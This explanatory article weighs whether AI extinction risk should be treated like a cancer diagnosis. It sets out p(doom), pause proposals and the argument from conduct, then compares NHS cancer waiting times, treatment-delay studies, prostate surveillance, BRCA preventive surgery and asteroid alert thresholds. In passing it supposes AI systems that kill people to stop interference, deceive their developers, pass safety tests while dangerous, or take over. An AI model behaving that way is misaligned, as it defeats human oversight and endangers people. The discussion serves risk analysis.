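# Is AI risk being treated as an emergency? The comparison with cancer treatment and other hazards

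## What the comparison with cancer says

The cancer comparison is an argument about how people should behave if they think artificial intelligence (AI) might kill everyone. After tests and perhaps a second opinion, a patient with a deadly tumour usually agrees to surgery, radiation or drugs that can cause months of illness, and hardly anyone thinks this excessive. Several prominent AI researchers put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 percent or more, yet most of them carry on with their jobs, as do most people who have read their estimates. According to the argument, people who face a similar chance of death should be willing to accept similar hardship.

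These researchers are worried about AI systems much more capable than today's. Developers do not yet have a reliable way to give such a system the aims they intend, which is called the alignment problem. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Goedecke describes how a system with alien aims could kill people deliberately, to stop them interfering, or incidentally, as builders pave over an anthill. Goedecke's list of plausible means starts with an engineered pathogen and a nuclear war. The term "AI catastrophe" covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of human control, even if people survive it.

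### Three terms

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at the high end with 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is at the low end and considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent, but also that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

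Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raise a different objection in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website: a single number hides what the speaker expects society to do. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. One thinks it is 20 percent whatever anyone does. The other thinks it is 2 percent if governments halt the most dangerous work and 29 percent if they do not, and gives governments a one-in-three chance of halting it, which also averages out at 20 percent. Only the second researcher's view gives anyone a reason to support a halt. A cancer doctor would normally quote separate odds with and without treatment, but p(doom) combines them into one number.

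Superintelligence, which does not exist yet, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. *Artificial general intelligence*, an article on BJGP Life, a British site for family doctors, treats advanced AI as a health risk. It describes the route to superintelligence that most worries people, in which an AI able to do AI research improves itself, the improved version does the research faster, and its abilities soon exceed human understanding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about this for many years, expects an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

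A pause is a temporary halt or delay in building more capable AI, by one company or by agreement among several companies or states. Proposals vary considerably in length and scope. Some company leaders now want to "pace the frontier", which the blogger Scott Alexander describes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) as coordinating to slow AI progress. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done without destroying humanity, which could take decades.

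### The 2023 statement and later comparisons

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced an early and much-cited public comparison between AI and other deadly hazards. In a single sentence, signatories including Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A preamble more than twice as long explained why the statement was so short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wanted to open up discussion because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

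The sentence is weaker than many later accounts of it and the press release's own headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories ranked priorities but gave no probability, proposed no measures and did not declare an emergency. Their choice of hazards also matters because governments deal with pandemics and nuclear weapons through laws, stockpiles and treaties, whereas a cancer patient can start treatment without other countries' cooperation.

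The cancer comparison has no standard author, and nobody has traced its first use. The closest published comparisons involve machines and poison. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation brought p(doom) to a mass audience, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, liken their book's title to the words of someone who sees a friend lifting a vial of poison. The poison comparison fits AI better in one respect, because people are choosing to build the thing that threatens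 them, whereas nobody chooses to grow a tumour. But it omits the main point of the cancer comparison, which is that the remedy hurts, because putting down a vial is painless.

Some people also cite cancer as a reason to develop AI faster. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, the podcast host Tristan Harris calls the hope of a cure one of the most common arguments from people racing to build superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reversed the medical comparison, likening building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

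### The argument in premises

Because the argument has no canonical text, any numbered version is a reconstruction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a precedent from the opposite side of the debate: it rebuilds arguments common in the press as lines of thought, without attributing every premise to a particular person. In the same spirit, the cancer comparison comes out like this:

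1. A patient with a substantial chance of dying from a tumour has good reason to accept tests, expense and harsh treatment without delay.
2. The patient has this reason because death is a very great and irreversible loss, because treatment lowers the chance of it, and because waiting makes treatment less likely to work.
3. Some people give AI a similar chance of killing everyone, themselves included.
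4. There are measures that would lower that chance, and waiting makes them less likely to work.
5. No other difference between the two cases cancels the reason.
6. Therefore the people who give AI such a chance have good reason to accept similarly heavy costs without delay.

In conversation, people tend to state only premises 1 and 3 and the conclusion. Most serious objections are to premises 4 and 5, which they usually leave out.

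The conclusion applies only to people who accept the risk estimate, and it gives no one else a reason to accept that estimate. It doesn't depend on any claim about future generations, because a person who dies in an AI catastrophe loses what a person who dies of cancer loses. The comparison also requires taking "similar chance" literally. "Deadly tumour" suggests a disease that kills most patients, but the right comparison for someone with a p(doom) of 10 percent is a patient with a one-in-ten chance of dying, who may reasonably be willing to endure less for treatment.

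### What people use it for

Some people use the comparison to urge stronger action. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even a 5 percent probability of killing every human being should cause extreme alarm, and that it far exceeds what would justify immediately shutting down the whole field of AI. *AI Might Kill Everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance at only 1 or 2 percent and still calls for international treaties and for spending a sizeable share of the US federal budget on alignment research. People who disagree widely about the probability can therefore still agree that more should be done. But a shutdown is a much more severe remedy than research funding, and the comparison alone doesn't establish which is warranted.

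Others argue that the researchers who give the warnings would not be so calm if they really believed their own figures. This is the argument from conduct, the inference that people who do not act as if they are in an emergency do not believe there is one. Goedecke reports a blunt form of it, in which a true believer would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, more carefully presumes that the researchers are sincere and asks why they have such trouble convincing anyone that they are. Wennerberg writes that most people who expected a 10 to 50 percent chance of extinction next year would be frantic, while these researchers make charts. Nobody doubts the sincerity of the protesters from the group Stop AI, some of whom police have arrested for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters.

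Alexander points out in reply that the company leaders who now give these warnings also gave them before they had companies, which is evidence against a marketing motive. Goedecke explains the conduct by noting that many researchers think somebody will build superintelligence regardless, that the first to succeed will be able to stop everyone else, and that an aligned system could save humanity. Somebody who believes all this has a reason to work harder in AI, and would look from the outside just like somebody who wasn't worried.

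The remaining target of criticism is the public. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, the British writer Craig Oliver (2026) described personal trainers at a gym who raised the end of the world, decided within thirty seconds that it would not happen, and went back to the shoulder presses. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a hypothetical reader who hears a researcher's warning and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, counters that the end of the world is an obsession of elites and that most people have bigger problems. Oliver does not think screaming would help. The millennium bug, a fault in how older software stored dates, did little damage in 2000 because thousands of people had spent two years fixing it, and a passer-by would have noticed nothing unusual about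 their behaviour.

The two accusations are hard to reconcile. Critics treat the researchers' calm behaviour as good evidence of what they believe, but when they accuse the public, they accept what people say they believe and call the calm a failing. A critic who makes both charges needs to explain why calm shows disbelief in a laboratory and complacency in a gym. Neither charge undermines the first use of the comparison, since a patient who ignores a tumour still has reason to treat it.

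### How an argument by analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that uses accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. Such arguments support their conclusions to varying degrees but do not prove them. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) adds that the same pattern of relations must hold among the parts of each case, though the parts themselves may be quite unlike. The comparison between cancer and AI risk can therefore still hold even though a tumour consists of cells and an AI of software.

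A long list of similarities does not help much either. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* points out that two things can share many properties without this being a reason to expect them to share another, so the argument needs extra premises. Drug testing shows what kind of premises it needs. If a drug damages the livers of rats, researchers suspect that it will damage human livers, because both species break the drug down in the same way. Rats' tails are irrelevant to this inference, but it would be much weaker if human livers lacked the enzyme that turns the drug into a poison. A similarity supports the conclusion when it is part of the reason the conclusion holds in the familiar case, and a difference undermines the argument when it removes that reason. For cancer, premise 2 states the reason, and five features of the patient's situation support it.

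**Diagnosis.** Doctors diagnose cancer by examining a biopsy under a microscope, and they base the prognosis on the records of earlier patients. Superintelligence has no earlier cases. One basic argument in *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher's essay in *New Scientist*, is that humans outcompeted other species through their cognitive abilities and drove many of them extinct, and that AI could do the same to humans. This argument is itself an analogy, so any doubt about it also applies to the diagnosis. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reasons that claims without testable hypotheses are not science, and that warnings about AI destroying humanity are therefore unfounded speculation.

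Preventive surgery may be a closer medical parallel than treatment for a tumour. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an AI professor describes having her ovaries removed at 35 because she inherited a mutation that might cause cancer. So people do accept drastic treatment before any disease appears. But doctors have followed many carriers of her mutation and know that about one in four develop breast cancer by 40. There are no comparable data for estimating the risk from superintelligence.

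**Time course.** In an emergency, delay itself adds serious harm, so people shorten or set aside normal procedures. A deadly condition is not always an emergency. Whether AI risk is one depends largely on how fast dangerous systems arrive and whether weaker ones give useful warning. Wennerberg cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that on the current path an AI able to match a laboratory's research staff will arrive in 2027. Readers of *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, disagreed about how much a slower path would help. One thought that three years with roughly human-level systems, before anything stronger, would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Another replied that AI is like a growing dragon: however slowly it grows, what its keepers learned from the harmless infant has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city.

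Unlike cancer drugs and operations, a worldwide pause on advanced AI has no track record, and one company's pause may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Goedecke also describes the belief that only superintelligence can secure humanity's long-term survival, whereas a tumour has no comparable benefit for the patient.

Like cancer treatment, a pause would have side effects, because it would delay any good AI might do, including cures. The professor in *The Atlantic* stands to gain more than most from a cure for cancer but still hopes for delays, partly because she does not expect AI to deliver one soon. The necessary data come from biological experiments and clinical trials, which cannot run at the speed of a computer. If she is wrong, the side effects of a pause would include deaths from cancer that an earlier cure would have prevented.

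**Consent.** A cancer patient decides only for themselves and can refuse an operation, and Boeing's passengers could get off the plane. People can't opt out of the risk from superintelligence, and they couldn't opt out of a global pause either, so whoever chooses either one chooses for everyone. This especially weakens the charge of complacency, because a member of the public with a p(doom) of 20 percent has no treatment to sign up for. They can vote, donate or protest, but each of those works only if many other people do it too.

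## How fast medicine treats cancer: clinical rules and trials

Doctors try to treat cancer quickly, but they usually measure the time in weeks, and for some tumours they advise no treatment unless the disease grows. The comparison with AI risk assumes that a patient with a deadly tumour accepts harsh treatment without delay. How much urgency it implies for AI therefore depends on which patient's case is used.

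### Minutes and hours

Emergency departments rank patients by how long each can safely wait. Under the Manchester Triage System, which many British hospitals use, a nurse gives each arriving patient one of five colours. Red patients should see a doctor immediately, orange within 10 minutes, yellow within an hour, green within two hours and blue within four. The nurse chooses the colour from the patient's symptoms and doesn't need a diagnosis. The colour doesn't reflect how deadly the condition is in the long run. Someone with a severe asthma attack goes ahead of someone whose cough comes from a lung tumour, although the tumour is much more likely to kill.

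In most strokes, a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and the tissue beyond it starts to die within minutes. The drug alteplase can dissolve the clot. Emberson and colleagues (2014), in *The Lancet*, pooled nine trials with 6,756 patients. Among patients who got the drug within three hours of the stroke, 33 percent recovered with little or no disability, compared with 23 percent of those who did not get it. Between three and four and a half hours, the figures were 35 and 30 percent, and after that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Hospitals therefore aim to give alteplase within an hour of the patient's arrival. They still scan the brain first, because some strokes are caused by bleeding, which the drug would make worse.

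Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, moves about as fast. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines recommend antibiotics within one hour if the patient is in shock or very probably has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors may take up to three hours for quick tests. Seymour and colleagues (2017) followed 49,331 patients in New York hospitals and found that the odds of dying in hospital rose by about 4 percent with each extra hour before staff completed the first round of treatment.

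Cancer produces some emergencies of this kind. When a tumour has spread to the spine and presses on the spinal cord, the patient can lose the ability to walk within days or hours, and often does not regain it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends an MRI scan within 24 hours for anyone with signs of cord compression. Chemotherapy can destroy so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection becomes lethal, so if such a patient has a fever, doctors give antibiotics before the laboratory has identified any germ.

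Acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, is the clearest case of treatment before diagnosis. Patients can bleed to death in the first days, so doctors start a drug derived from vitamin A as soon as they suspect the disease, before a genetic test confirms it. A few days of the drug do little harm to a patient who turns out to have a different illness, but doctors would be much more reluctant to remove an organ on the same evidence.

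### From a symptom to a treatment

Most people with cancer have none of these complications and go through more steps before treatment. A family doctor refers them to a hospital, where specialists arrange scans and take a biopsy. If a pathologist finds cancer, further scans show its stage, or how far it has spread. Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists then meet to recommend a treatment, and the patient decides whether to have it. These steps take time, but the result of each can change what doctors do next. For example, an operation that would cure a tumour confined to the bowel may not help a patient whose cancer has already spread to the liver and lungs.

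The sequence starts at a low level of suspicion. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), the guideline that family doctors in England use, recommends urgent referral for most combinations of symptoms if the chance that cancer is causing them (the positive predictive value) is at least 3 percent. At exactly 3 percent, 97 of every 100 people referred do not have cancer.

Few of the recommendations in the previous guideline corresponded to a risk below 5 percent. NICE's committee wanted to catch more cancers, weighed the financial costs and clinical drawbacks of referring more people, and settled on 3 percent without deriving the number from a formula. In a later reply to critics, NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* described the approach as based on consensus but pragmatic, and said stakeholders found it broadly reasonable. The committee required less suspicion when a patient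 had more to lose or the next step was easier. It went below 3 percent for children and young people, without naming a figure, and it did not apply the threshold to tests that a family doctor can easily order, such as a blood test or a chest X-ray.

A p(doom) of 10 percent is more than three times NICE's threshold, but NICE's figure is the chance of having cancer, which many people survive. A patient above the threshold is also entitled only to an investigation. Doctors don't start chemotherapy on a 3 percent suspicion, because the more a treatment would harm a healthy person, the more likely the disease must be to justify it.

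GP referrals for suspected cancer have deadlines ranging from 48 hours to two weeks, depending on urgency, according to NICE's *Helping GPs make an early diagnosis of cancer*. Cancer Research UK's *NICE guideline (NG12) for recognition and referral of suspected cancer*, a summary poster for doctors, lists a 48-hour limit only for a full blood count, which can reveal leukaemia, and a two-week limit for other urgent investigations.

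The National Health Service (NHS) then has three national standards, which NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times, June 2026* (2026) lists with the latest results:

- Within 28 days of an urgent referral, 80 percent of people should know whether they have cancer. The target was 75 percent until April 2026. In June, 79.0 percent did.
- Within 31 days of the decision to treat, 96 percent of patients should start treatment. In June, 92.2 percent did.
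- Within 62 days of an urgent referral, 85 percent of patients with cancer should start their first treatment. In June, 69.9 percent did.

The official goal is therefore about two months from suspicion to treatment, and the NHS often misses it. *Cancer waiting time targets*, by the health research charity the Nuffield Trust, reports that England last met its two-month target in late 2013. Cancer Research UK's *Can the National Cancer Plan deliver faster care and better outcomes* (2026) reports that around 51,500 people waited longer than 62 days in the first half of 2026. Performance has improved somewhat since June, but EconoTimes' *NHS England's 62-Day Cancer Treatment Rate Falls to 70.7%* (2026) reports that the share of patients treated within 62 days fell slightly, from 71.9 percent in August to 70.7 percent in September. Every hospital trust is supposed to reach 80 percent by March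 2027.

The 28-day result also overstates how quickly people with cancer are diagnosed, because most urgent referrals end in an all-clear, which often takes less work than a diagnosis. Cancer Research UK's *Just half of urgently referred cancer patients are diagnosed on time* (2025) reports that only about half of those who had cancer learned of it within 28 days. For cancers of the lower digestive tract, 43.5 percent did.

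Some of the longest waits are for patients with fast-growing disease. Healthcare Today's *Delays in treatment for lymphoma* (2026) reports that, in a national audit, nearly half of people with aggressive lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, were not treated within the NHS target time. The chair of the charity Radiotherapy UK partly blames shortages of staff and equipment, EconoTimes reports. A society can take a danger seriously and set deadlines for dealing with it, yet still fail to pay for enough scanners, so missed targets alone are not evidence that Britain takes cancer lightly.

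### What delay costs

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay comes from *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020), a review in the medical journal BMJ. It included only studies that compared patients who waited different lengths of time for treatment meant to cure them, and that accounted for age, cancer stage, type of treatment and general health. Of 275 articles read in full, 34 qualified. These covered 1,272,681 patients and seven types of cancer: bladder, breast, colon, rectum, lung, cervix, and head and neck.

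The studies reported waits in different ways, so the reviewers converted every result into a hazard ratio for each four weeks of delay. A hazard ratio of 1.08 means that at any given time after treatment, patients who waited four weeks longer were dying at an 8 percent higher rate. The ratios for surgery were all between 1.06 and 1.08, while those for drug treatment and radiotherapy varied more.

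| Treatment | Hazard ratio per four weeks of delay | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breast surgery | 1.08 | 1.03 to 1.13 |
| Colon surgery | 1.06 | 1.01 to 1.12 |
| Head and neck surgery | 1.06 | 1.04 to 1.08 |
| Lung surgery | 1.06 | 0.93 to 1.19 |
| Chemotherapy after breast surgery | 1.09 | 1.07 to 1.11 |
| Chemotherapy after bowel surgery | 1.13 | 1.09 to 1.17 |
| Chemotherapy after lung surgery | 1.01 | 0.99 to 1.04 |
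| Breast surgery after initial chemotherapy | 1.28 | 1.05 to 1.56 |
| Main radiotherapy for head and neck cancer | 1.09 | 1.05 to 1.14 |
| Radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery | 0.98 | 0.88 to 1.09 |

The added risk compounds with longer waits. An eight-week delay raises the death rate after breast surgery by 17 percent (1.08 × 1.08), and a 12-week delay raises it by 26 percent. Hanna and colleagues assume that 12 of every 100 women die if surgery is prompt, so a four-week delay would bring the number to about 13 and a 12-week delay to about 15. They estimate that a year in which every British woman with breast cancer waited an extra 12 weeks for surgery would lead to 1,400 more deaths. For one patient, a four-week delay adds roughly as much risk of death as a delay of an hour or two in sepsis, although the two studies measured death over different periods.

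It is hard to be sure that the delay causes the deaths, because researchers cannot ethically assign patients to wait, so every study in the review was observational. Frail patients, who would have died sooner anyway, may wait longer because doctors must first treat a heart condition, which makes delay look worse than it is. Doctors also treat the sickest patients fastest, and patients who survive a long wait may have had slow-growing tumours, both of which can make delay look less harmful than it is. The reviewers also warn that their figures apply only to waits of about four to 16 weeks and cannot show whether a shorter delay is safe.

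Later reviews suggest that the harm from waiting depends strongly on the cancer. For a 12-week delay in breast cancer, *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* puts the hazard ratio for death from any cause at 1.39, which is higher than Hanna's estimate. *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer*, which combines 20 studies, also finds more deaths with delay. For lung cancer, however, *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* reports a ratio of 1.01 after 12 weeks. It seems unlikely that a three-month delay is harmless in lung cancer, and a real effect may be hidden because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first. Results also varied so much between the lung cancer studies that their average is not very informative.

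A French review, *Delayed care for patients with newly diagnosed cancer due to COVID-19* (2021), found between 0.5 percent more deaths per week of delay and 169 percent more per 12 weeks, except in slow-growing lymphomas and low-risk prostate cancer. Hanna and colleagues had left out prostate cancer because delays of this length probably don't raise mortality from it. In a *Guardian* analysis that EconoTimes summarises, 70.1 percent of prostate cancer patients started treatment within 62 days, compared with 56.5 percent of head and neck cancer patients, even though waiting does more harm in head and neck cancer.

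Even strong advocates of faster cancer treatment don't want doctors to skip steps. Hanna and colleagues want to cut the time from diagnosis to treatment from weeks to days, but they insist that patients should complete the appropriate tests and be fit enough for treatment before it starts. They add that allowing time for a second opinion can lead to better care. They object to delays that produce no information, such as waiting for a free operating theatre.

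### Watching a cancer instead of treating it

Some patients with a confirmed cancer do best to delay treatment. Under active surveillance, doctors monitor the tumour closely and treat it only if it progresses. The strongest evidence comes from ProtecT, a British trial. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) published its 15-year results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 took a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that tends to rise with prostate cancer. Doctors found cancer that had not spread beyond the prostate in 2,664 of them, and 1,643 of those men agreed to be assigned a treatment at random. One group had surgery to remove the prostate, one had radiotherapy, and the third had active monitoring, which meant a PSA test every three months in the first year and every six to 12 months after that. If a man's PSA rose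 by half within a year, or if he or his doctor became worried, they reviewed his case and could switch to treatment.

| Outcome after a median of 15 years | Active monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 | 117 | 115 |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
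| Started long-term hormone treatment | 69 (12.7%) | 40 (7.2%) | 42 (7.7%) |

About 97 percent of the men in every group had not died of prostate cancer, and the differences in deaths between groups could easily have been due to chance. Of the 356 men who died during the trial, only 45 died of prostate cancer. But during the first six years, surgery did more harm than monitoring to sexual function and bladder control, and radiotherapy did more harm to sexual and bowel function, according to *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*. Cancerworld's *Localised prostate cancer active monitoring* reports that urinary and sexual problems can last up to 12 years.

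Waiting still carried risks. Cancer spread in about twice as many of the monitored men, and some had to take drugs that suppress testosterone as a result. The trial had so few deaths that it could have missed a real difference. Its results are compatible with surgery cutting prostate cancer deaths by about two-thirds or raising them by more than a third. Of the monitored group, 61 percent eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. Another 133 men, about a quarter of the group, were still alive without having had any treatment for their cancer.

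Doctors also had trouble telling at the start whose cancer was dangerous. About half of the 104 men whose cancer spread had started with tumours of the lowest grade. When men had early surgery, pathologists often found more aggressive or extensive cancer in the removed prostate than the biopsy had shown. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of care for low-risk prostate cancer, cautions against applying the trial's figures directly to today's patients, who usually have an initial MRI scan and closer monitoring. Better tests should make surveillance safer by letting doctors exclude men who need immediate treatment.

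Surveillance works for these men because the disease usually grows slowly, regular tests reveal most dangerous changes, and treatment after such a change still often succeeds. A plan to keep building more capable AI while watching for warning signs relies on the same conditions. It fails if a system can become dangerous between tests, or can pass a test while dangerous, as some of the low-grade tumours did.

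### Harmless cancers

ProtecT also illustrates overdiagnosis, a drawback of looking for disease in which doctors find a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike with a false positive, the biopsy does find cancer, but the tumour would have stayed small or the patient would have died of something else first. *Paradigm Shifting Research*, a review of studies on urological cancers, describes how PSA testing found many more prostate cancers early but also led doctors to treat many men whose tumours were unlikely to threaten their lives.

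In 2012 an independent panel led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot reviewed the British breast screening programme. It estimated that inviting 10,000 women to regular mammograms from age 50 for 20 years prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer and leads to 129 cases of overdiagnosis. For each death prevented, about three women have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs for a cancer that would never have caused them problems.

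No one can tell which three women were overdiagnosed. The panel inferred the number from old trials in which researchers offered screening to one group of women and not to another. If screening only found cancers earlier, the number of cancers diagnosed in the unscreened group should have caught up over the years as tumours began to cause symptoms. It did not catch up completely, and the remaining gap is an estimate of overdiagnosis. An individual woman who was treated and survived has no such comparison for her own case, so she will naturally believe that the treatment saved her.

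A pause in AI development would leave the same uncertainty. Suppose testers find a model that deceives its developers, governments halt the work, and no catastrophe follows. The deception was real, but nobody could observe what would have happened without the halt. Researchers can estimate the effects of screening by comparing large groups of people, but they have no second world to compare with ours. This is a reason to weigh the downsides of a pause carefully, but it does not show that a pause would be a mistake. The British panel concluded that breast screening should continue despite the same uncertainty.

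### Surgery before there is a tumour

The patients in all these studies already had a tumour or a symptom. Preventive surgery, the closer parallel to AI risk, is for people with neither, such as women who carry a harmful mutation in BRCA1 or BRCA2, genes that help cells repair damaged DNA. Kuchenbaecker and colleagues (2017) followed nearly 10,000 carriers and estimated that 72 percent of women with a BRCA1 mutation and 69 percent of those with a BRCA2 mutation develop breast cancer by age 80. For ovarian cancer, the estimates were 44 and 17 percent. Among women in general, about 13 percent develop breast cancer and less than 2 percent develop ovarian cancer.

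Surgeons can remove the breasts or ovaries of high-risk women before cancer develops. Domchek and colleagues (2010) followed 2,482 women with BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations in Europe and North America. None of the 247 who had both breasts removed developed breast cancer over about three years, compared with 98 of the 1,372 who kept them. Three percent of the women who had their ovaries and fallopian tubes removed died during the study, compared with 10 percent of those who did not. The women chose whether to have surgery, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gap.

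Preventive surgery does certain harm to avert a cancer that is only probable, so some of the women harmed would never have had cancer. Removing the ovaries ends a woman's fertility and brings on menopause at once, often more than ten years early. Without hormone treatment, this early menopause weakens the bones and probably raises the risk of heart disease. Removing the breasts is major surgery that usually involves reconstruction and a permanent loss of sensation.

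US guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network recommend that carriers have their ovaries removed, but only advise doctors to discuss removing the breasts, even though breast cancer is more likely. This is partly because annual MRI scans find most breast cancers in carriers while they are still small. Nobody has found a comparable test for ovarian cancer. In a British trial with more than 200,000 women from the general population, Menon and colleagues (2021) found that yearly screening did not reduce deaths from the disease. The case for drastic prevention is therefore strongest when patients can't rely on the disease being detected early enough.

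The timing of the operation also depends on the risk. A woman has the mutation from birth, but the same guidelines suggest removing the ovaries between 35 and 40 for BRCA1, ideally after she has had the children she wants. Most women with BRCA2 can wait until 40 to 45, because their ovarian cancers tend to come later. Before 35, waiting adds very little risk and preserves a great deal, including the ability to have children. The AI professor who wrote in *The Atlantic* about having her ovaries removed at 35 was following this kind of schedule.

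Even with good data, women in the same position choose differently. Metcalfe and colleagues (2019) surveyed 6,223 carriers in ten countries and found that 65 percent had had their ovaries removed and 28 percent had had both breasts removed. About half had the breast surgery in the United States, compared with fewer than 5 percent in Poland. This gap doesn't show that Polish women disbelieve their test results, since they may have had different advice, insurance or feelings about surgery. So people facing the same probability of a deadly disease can reasonably respond differently, even when the remedy is known to work.

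### What "treated like cancer" would mean

If governments treated AI risk as the NHS is supposed to treat cancer, they would order investigations at a fairly low level of suspicion and set a deadline for reporting the results. They would decide beforehand which findings call for a harsher step, as the ProtecT doctors did with a 50 percent rise in PSA, and choose the remedy once they knew how advanced the problem was. An immediate worldwide shutdown based on a probability alone would not fit this practice.

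People who want an AI shutdown now can still find support in medicine, but only in less typical cases. A patient with a compressed spinal cord could lose the ability to walk if doctors took a week to plan treatment carefully. A woman with a BRCA1 mutation has her ovaries removed because no test would reliably find the cancer in time. Shutdown advocates who cite either case have to argue that AI could do irreversible harm very quickly or without adequate warning, which a high p(doom) does not establish by itself.

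Under the ordinary timetable in England, a hospital that receives an urgent referral for suspected cancer must aim to give the patient an answer within 28 days. NHS England publishes the results every month, including how often hospitals miss the target. When an AI researcher announces a p(doom) of 20 percent, nobody is required to act by a set date.

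## How other hazards are declared emergencies: official thresholds and alert levels

For some hazards, officials have agreed in advance how much danger justifies an alarm. Astronomers warn governments about an asteroid once its chance of hitting Earth passes 1 percent, and the World Health Organization (WHO) uses written criteria to decide whether an epidemic is an international emergency. These hazards, like AI, threaten many people at once, whereas a tumour threatens one person.

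### Asteroids

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, tracks asteroids and reports dangerous ones to the United Nations. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies work together, plans how to deflect them. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out three thresholds, which date from 2017:

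- IAWN issues a warning if an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth.
- SMPAG starts planning space missions if the chance is above 1 percent, the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years.
- Countries should start preparing on the ground if the chance is above 10 percent, the object is larger than 20 metres and the impact would come within 20 years.

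The 1 percent figure is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late, and SMPAG also wanted a number the public could understand. Ground preparations have a higher threshold because planners first need to know roughly where the asteroid would land. Missions have a lower one because a spacecraft can take many years to build and reach its target, so work has to start while an impact is still unlikely.

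IAWN first used the rule for 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide that a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. Three orbit-calculation centres soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). The estimated chance of impact passed 1 percent on 27 January (IAWN, 2025). Two days later, IAWN informed SMPAG and the UN in *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) that the chance was 1.3 percent and that an impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The UN's space office sent national delegations a circular, its first for an asteroid.

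The space agencies then decided to wait. SMPAG met on 31 January and again on 5 February, when the chance of impact had reached 1.6 percent, and both times judged it too early to recommend a mission. It planned to reconsider by early May. IAWN's steering committee also decided in advance to issue another notice if the chance rose above 10 percent, fell below 1 percent, or was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view in April. The asteroid would not be visible again until 2028, which would leave only about four years to respond.

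Meanwhile, observatories kept measuring the asteroid as it faded, moving from smaller telescopes to ones with mirrors about two metres wide, and later to some of the largest in the world. The estimated chance of an impact with Earth peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it the next day. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004 percent, or 1 in 26,000, and closed the alert. A year later, NASA (2026) also ruled out an impact with the Moon.

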